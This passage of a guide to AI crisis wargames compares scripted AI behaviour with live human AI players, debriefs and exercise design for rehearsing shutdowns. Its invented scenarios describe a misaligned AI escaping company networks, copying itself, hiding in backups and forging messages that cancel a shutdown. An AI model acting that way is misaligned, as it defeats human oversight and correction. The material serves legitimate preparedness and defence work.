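People can also change their minds without learning anything true. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that after almost 200 hours of Intelligence Rising, the facilitators had become much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. The facilitators had also become more willing to accept China "winning" the race, particularly if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. These conclusions may be sensible, but the facilitators may partly have persuaded themselves, since it was their own game. A separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants was still to come when the paper was published in 2024.

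Experienced organisers' opinions are another source of evidence. In *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*, Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds until their views settle. In the first round, 16 researchers and professionals identified 40 features of discussion-based crisis exercises. After two more rounds, they reached consensus on 29 of them.

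The experts agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debrief were critical, but that fidelity, or how closely an exercise resembles a real crisis, wasn't essential. The 29 features include some that the experts agreed mattered less than people might think, so they are not a checklist.

The finding about fidelity is somewhat reassuring for organisers who can't find a brilliant AI player. A discussion about who has the authority to close a data centre can be worthwhile even if the AI is represented crudely. Applying the finding to a test of whether a shutdown plan works would be risky, because the answer depends on how the AI behaves. The experts also judged what helps people learn from exercises in general, and Wallace and colleagues didn't measure whether participants in a more realistic exercise learned more.

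An organiser could measure learning with two short written tests. Before the game, each player reads a one-page description of an incident, such as a model that has stopped answering its developers, and writes down whom to call and what to ask. Two weeks after the game, they do the same for a different incident. Half the players should get the two incidents in the opposite order, in case one is easier. One person then marks all the answers without knowing which came first or which kind of game each player attended. If the organiser assigns players at random to a scripted or a live AI, they can fairly compare the two methods by how much each group improved, though detecting a small difference would take many players.

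### False lessons and the debrief

Even when a game goes well, players may mistake one person's style for the way AIs behave. UK Fight Club attributed its attacker's conventional plan partly to his training as a regular army officer. The defender, a reservist with less formal training, was more flexible. In an AI game, a security engineer may have the AI break into computer systems, and the officials who face it will leave worried about password security. A former diplomat given the same goals may have the AI bargain instead.

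Such habits are hard to leave behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents from different parties. Playing an AI is presumably harder. In the debrief, the facilitator can pick two turning points and ask someone else who has the AI's briefing what they would have done, then have the AI player explain the real choice. If the second person would have bargained, the officials know that the break-ins came at least partly from the engineer.

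With a script, the more likely mistake is for players to treat the story as a forecast. Robot Insurgency feels like a prediction because it is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. But Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how a loss of control might occur. They chose the scenario because the harm could be very large.

The scriptwriter can correct this impression by reading out the facts chosen for convenience. For example, the players in Robot Insurgency learn after a week who attacked them. The facilitator can ask which of their recommendations would change if they had needed six months to find out, or if the AI had answered messages. The players would probably still want backup communications, so that recommendation doesn't depend much on the script. A plan to wait for proof before contacting China might look much worse.

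A team that loses may blame the umpire and learn nothing. Sometimes the team is right, and the umpire should then admit it. Otherwise the umpire can show what would have happened if the disputed ruling had gone the other way. Suppose the AI had two independent ways out of the company's network, each with a 60 per cent chance of working, and the company disputes the ruling that the first one worked. If that attempt had failed, the AI would still have had a 60 per cent chance with the second. The company's mistake was to leave two ways out, which gave the AI an 84 per cent chance of escaping (1 − 0.4²) before it tried either.

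Senior people may find this hard to hear in front of their staff. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed about how far an exercise should hold participants accountable. It seems sensible to discuss the gaps in the plan rather than who was responsible for them, at least while everyone is in the room.

A live AI player can explain what the AI's side believed at each stage, which neither the umpire's notes nor a script records. The debrief after UK Fight Club's battle shows the value of such an account, because it revealed that the attacker had twice misread the defender's fire. He was certain that nobody had seen his troops on the slopes, so when mortar shells began to land he thought the defender was guessing. In fact, a scout had spotted one of his platoons. When shells later hit another platoon, he concluded that the defender had discovered where it was gathering. This time the defender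 had been guessing, and had asked for the fire many minutes earlier.

At the end, both players thought they were about to lose. The defender had almost run out of ammunition, and the attacker had lost too many soldiers to continue, but neither knew about the other's trouble. An umpire watching from outside could see both sides, which was particularly useful in the discussion.

Something similar could easily happen between a company and an AI. The company gives up its search after finding nothing for a month, then learns in the debrief that the AI player had one copy left and expected to lose it the next day. The company's team can ask the AI player what they thought the company knew, which of its actions worried them most and what would have made them give up. A scriptwriter can explain why the copy moved on Tuesday, but can't say whether the search worried it, because no one was making its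 decisions during the search. An improvising umpire can try to answer, but knew all along how close the search had come.

Such an account could have helped the players in Robot Insurgency, who had to guess the silent AI's goals and asked for a better understanding of what might motivate it. A live AI player could have told them whether their guesses were right, but the answer would have applied only to the AI in that game.

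## Choosing and combining the two methods

Many organisers want runs they can compare, which a script gives, and an account of the AI's thinking, which a live player gives. Several designs combine the two methods. Nobody seems to have tested a way of choosing between them for games about AI, so the procedure below is based on argument and on the advice of military gamers, who decide a game's purpose before designing it.

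### Five questions, in order

| Question | Use a script or an umpire if | Use a live AI player if |
|---|---|---|
| What is the game for? | Players will practise a procedure, or many groups will list what they lack | Players will test a plan, or the organisers want AI moves they haven't thought of |
| Must the AI react to the players? | The staff can foresee its reactions, or it would do much the same anyway | Its next move depends on what the players do, and the staff can't foresee it |
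| How many runs will there be, and will anyone compare them? | Many, and somebody will compare them | One or a few, each judged on its own |
| Who can play the AI, and who can umpire? | Only one person knows enough about AI | Two people do, and both are free for the whole game |
| What must the debrief deliver? | The same list or measurements from every group | An account of the AI side's reasoning |

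The purpose comes first because the other answers depend on it. In the UK Ministry of Defence's design steps, the designer of a training game decides what effect it should have on the players, while the designer of an analytical game decides what to examine and how to measure it. NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests at most three or four objectives, and a second game if the sponsor has more. Even two objectives can be too many. If one is to practise a shutdown and the other is to find out whether a clever AI could defeat it, two short games would be better than one long one.

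The staff can test whether the AI must react to the players by writing down three very different decisions the players might make and the AI's next move after each. If the move is always the same, a fixed script is enough. If the moves differ but the staff agree on them, they can write a branching script. If the staff disagree about what the AI would do, someone should probably choose its moves during play.

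The number of runs affects staff time as well as comparison. A script saves staff time overall once there are enough runs to make up for the time spent writing it, about seven in the invented example of staff costs.

An organiser with only one AI expert should usually make that person the umpire, since even a gifted AI player depends on good rulings, and have them write a branching script for an outsider to check. An analytical game also needs analysts, and NATO recommends at least one or two for each team of players. A study with three teams may therefore need six, in addition to anyone playing the AI.

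An organiser may not have time to prepare a script. According to Markley, the US Army War College's staff start planning about 100 days before a game, and the US Naval War College allows six and a half to seven and a half months before full testing begins. A two-hour crisis game needs far less time, but an organiser with only a few days will probably have to let the umpire improvise.

For the debrief, it helps to know who is supposed to answer the game's question. Perla and Markowitz (2009) report in *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* that the Naval War College distinguishes games where taking part is the goal, games where the players work out the answer themselves, and games whose records analysts study afterwards. Either method can work when taking part is the goal. Players who must work out the answer gain most from questioning a live AI player before they finish. Analysts usually prefer a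 script because it makes the records easier to compare.

If the answers conflict, the organiser should normally choose the method that suits the game's purpose. But an organiser who wants to test a plan and can't find anyone to play the AI well should postpone the game, or script the AI and call the event a discussion of the plan.

### An AI player who takes directions from the staff

The AI player can sit with the control staff and choose moves within limits that they set. Opposing teams in military games often work this way. In Marine Corps University's *5-33 Red Cell*, the people playing the enemy answer to the intelligence staff. They react to friendly forces as a thinking enemy would, but work from a prepared table of enemy actions. The staff keep tighter control in the US Army War College exercise that Perla and Markowitz describe, which has no independent enemy. Faculty members play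 the enemy's part. They plan each day's events beforehand, then adjust them or switch to another prepared sequence as the students make decisions.

In an AI game, the directions might be "stay inside the company's network until noon" and "leave hospitals alone", with the AI player deciding everything else. NATO also suggests that the opposing team help write the scenario, which would let the AI player point out an opening that makes no sense from the AI's point of view.

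When staff direct the AI player, the organiser can't claim that a surviving plan withstood an AI side doing its best, which is the strongest claim a game can support. NATO warns that a weak opposing team can almost guarantee the result a sponsor wants. The staff should publish their directions with the results and keep the AI player from seeing the other teams' orders, which is harder when everybody shares a room.

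The control staff can also end up playing against themselves. Peter Pellegrino, a wargamer at the Naval War College, warned Perla and Markowitz about games in which one member of the control staff sets a problem and another solves it, without any player taking part. For example, the AI player might attack a bank, and the staff member acting as the bank might repair the damage before any team hears of it. The umpire can prevent this by asking, before each move, which players will have a decision to make because of it.

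### A scripted opening followed by live play

The staff can script the first turn and then hand the AI to a live player. This way, everyone begins with the same evidence, and the AI player has time to settle in. The Army War College's exercise opens with operations under way, because students otherwise sit waiting for detailed guidance from the team above them. An AI game could open an hour after a company disconnects a suspicious model, so the players have to decide what to do next.

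The players can't prevent anything in the opening, and the AI player inherits decisions they might not have made. For example, an AI that has already left an obvious billing record may not suit a player who wants to be patient. Runs are also comparable only up to the handover.

The handover can go wrong if the story skips forward. In one military game that Perla and Markowitz recount, the control staff moved the clock forward between days of play and had the enemy change its whole line of advance. When a general asked what Blue's aircraft had been doing in the meantime, the staff said the aircraft had followed the players' last instructions and bombed the enemy's empty positions. The staff of an AI game could easily repeat this mistake by having a copy of the AI move to a new server over a skipped weekend and assuming that the company's engineers kept watching the old one. Before skipping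 time, the umpire should ask both sides what would make them change their plans.

### A live player with a menu of moves

A live player can also choose from a list. Wargame Developments (2019) lists the "Multiple Choice Game" as a recognised type in its handbook, and NATO recommends cards or sheets that limit what players can submit. An AI player might choose from eight moves, such as copying itself, forging an email, offering help and doing nothing. The staff can work out the odds for each before play, which saves the umpire time.

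A short menu still leaves the AI hard to predict. If the AI player picks one of eight moves each round and can repeat moves, a four-round game has 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences. The staff can also count how often different AI players choose to forge an email and compare the counts across runs.

None of those sequences includes a move the designers didn't think of, so the organiser loses the main benefit of having a live player in a game meant to discover new strategies. The organiser can recover part of that benefit by adding a blank line at the bottom of the menu, where the AI player writes the move he or she would have preferred. The staff then consider adding that move to the next version.

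### Live games first, scripts afterwards

Staff can use live games to find strategies, then write them into fixed scripts. The Royal Navy did something similar during the Second World War. Its Western Approaches Tactical Unit, described by the UK Ministry of Defence, used wargames to study U-boat attacks on convoys. Players commanding the escorts watched through a screen that restricted their view. The unit first studied how a U-boat would best attack at night. The games suggested that it would slip in among the merchant ships and use them as cover, which proved correct. The unit also taught courses to officers about to join the escorts.

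The navy could check its theory against real attacks, but nobody can yet do that for most of what a misaligned AI might attempt. When a strategy comes out of a live AI game, we therefore know only that one clever person thought of it and one umpire allowed it.

To freeze a strategy, the staff need the AI player's reasons as well as the moves. If the next company checks its bills in round one, the umpire can still use "Moves whenever the company checks its bills, because it can read the accountant's email", but "Moved to a second server in round three" would be little help. A frozen AI won't adapt to a new defence during the repeated runs. The organiser can find out which scripts have become too easy to beat by running an occasional live game.

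### Three worked commissions

These three commissions are invented.

| | Ministers' rehearsal | Shutdown study | Company workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Branching script | Two strategies frozen from live games | Live AI player |
| Players, apart from the AI | 8 ministers | 6 in each run | 10 employees |
| Control staff | Facilitator, expert briefer, umpire, notetaker | Facilitator, umpire and notetaker in each of two rooms | Facilitator, umpire, technical adviser, notetaker |
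| Length | 2 hours | 3 hours per run | 8 hours in all |
| Runs | 1 trial, then 1 with ministers | 3 live, 20 scripted, then 1 live | 2 |

A government wants eight ministers to rehearse the first day of a loss-of-control crisis. They have two hours, and the prime minister wants a list of decisions that nobody currently has the authority to make. A branching script suits them because the purpose is practice, the AI needs to react only in ways the staff can foresee, and the game will run only once.

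The facilitator, playing the head of the civil service, spends ten minutes on the opening briefing. Officials have disconnected one data centre under standing orders, and staff at a second are asking whether to do the same. The ministers then have 30 minutes to decide. The umpire takes five minutes to choose the next briefing, in which the AI's remaining copies go quiet if the ministers have announced the disconnection publicly and keep moving if they haven't. A second 30-minute turn and another five-minute pause follow, then a 15-minute turn in which the ministers decide what must happen by midnight. That leaves 25 minutes for the debrief.

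NATO advises organisers to assume that players won't read a thick briefing pack, so the ministers get one page and a mock news bulletin. Their private secretaries play a trial game a week earlier, because the Naval War College warns that people who built a game tend to underestimate how long newcomers need. Nobody may attribute a remark to a minister afterwards, a rule that the Army War College normally applies to its own games. The prime minister can learn from the rehearsal who lacks authority, but not whether the shutdown would work. If the ministers return next year, an AI player directed by the staff could take over after the first turn.

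Researchers want to compare two shutdown policies over 20 runs. Officials either disconnect every suspect data centre at once or do it in stages while investigators trace the AI's copies. The runs must be comparable, but the researchers don't know what the AI would do, so they start with three live games, each with a different AI player. They then choose two of the resulting strategies to use unchanged in the 20 runs. In one, the copies hide in backups, and in the other, the AI forges messages cancelling the shutdown.

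The researchers borrow an idea from the Army War College's exercise, which runs two versions of its fictional world side by side from the same start, with half the students in each. In each of ten sessions, they split twelve new players at random between two rooms, one for each policy. Both rooms face the same AI strategy, and each strategy appears in five sessions. The umpires swap policies between sessions so that a generous umpire doesn't always help the same policy. Each run has a 20-minute briefing, four 30-minute turns, ten minutes for players to write down their reasons and a 30-minute debrief. The staff reveal the AI's strategy in writing, and only after the last session, so that nobody can warn later players.

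The scripts can't include the results, or the policy would make no difference, so the umpires need fixed odds instead. Five engineers and officials estimate the odds independently and reveal their numbers at the same time, a method Epstein takes from the wargamer Tom Mouat. The researchers use the middle estimate.

Those odds limit what the study can find. If the five experts think forged messages work better during a slow shutdown, the staged policy will do worse because of their opinion. Luck also affects the results. With ten runs for each policy, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 22 percentage points if each policy succeeds about half the time. The researchers should therefore concentrate on what the players do, such as how long each team takes to disconnect the last data centre, how many exceptions it makes for hospitals and whether it abandons its policy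 halfway. In a final live game, a new AI player reads the results and tries to defeat the policy that did better.

Suppose an AI company runs a workshop to find out where its plan for dealing with an escaped model fails. It needs a live AI player, preferably an outsider with computer security experience, because the AI has to react, the debrief must produce changes to the plan, and nobody will calculate a success rate.

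| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Briefing. The AI player receives the AI's goals in another room |
| 09:30 | First run, in four 30-minute turns |
| 11:30 | The AI player explains how the plan failed or nearly failed, and the company amends it |
| 12:30 | Lunch |
| 13:15 | Second run from the same starting point, with the amended plan and a new AI player |
| 15:15 | Break, while everyone writes down what they would change |
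| 15:30 | Debrief, until 17:00 |

The second AI player arrives at lunchtime and hears nothing about the morning. Using a second player takes an extra half-day of somebody's time, but it shows whether the amended plan works against a different person's ideas. If the company stores the plan on a network that the model can read, both AI players get a copy.

For rulings, the company can borrow a Marine Corps technique that Perla and Markowitz describe. Each side plans in secret, then both discuss what happened, and the control staff rule only if the two sides can't agree. This works well once a clash is in the open, because the company's engineers know how quickly they can disconnect a server. The umpire and the technical adviser still have to settle in private anything the company hasn't noticed.

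The person who wrote the plan shouldn't be the umpire, and the chief executive should speak last in the debrief. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a business wargame at the manufacturer FMC, whose head kept rejecting his team's finding that he was pursuing the wrong merger. The team repeated the game several times with different assumptions and got the same result. When he finally asked why nobody had told him, an employee replied that the merger had been his idea.

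### Judging someone else's game

Somebody who reads that officials "contained the AI in eight games out of ten" can put four questions to the organisers:

- Who chose the AI's goals? If they rolled dice, ask how many of the ten AIs were misaligned.
- Who chose its moves? Ask what the staff told that person not to do, and whether he or she could see the other teams' secret orders.
- Who decided the results? Be wary if the same person also chose the AI's moves or wrote the plan under test. Ask how many endings would have changed if one ruling had gone the other way.
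- What did the staff record? The minimum is every AI move, the odds that the umpire set before the roll, each time the staff intervened and each time they restarted the game. Without those records, an outsider can't tell eight good shutdowns from eight generous rulings.
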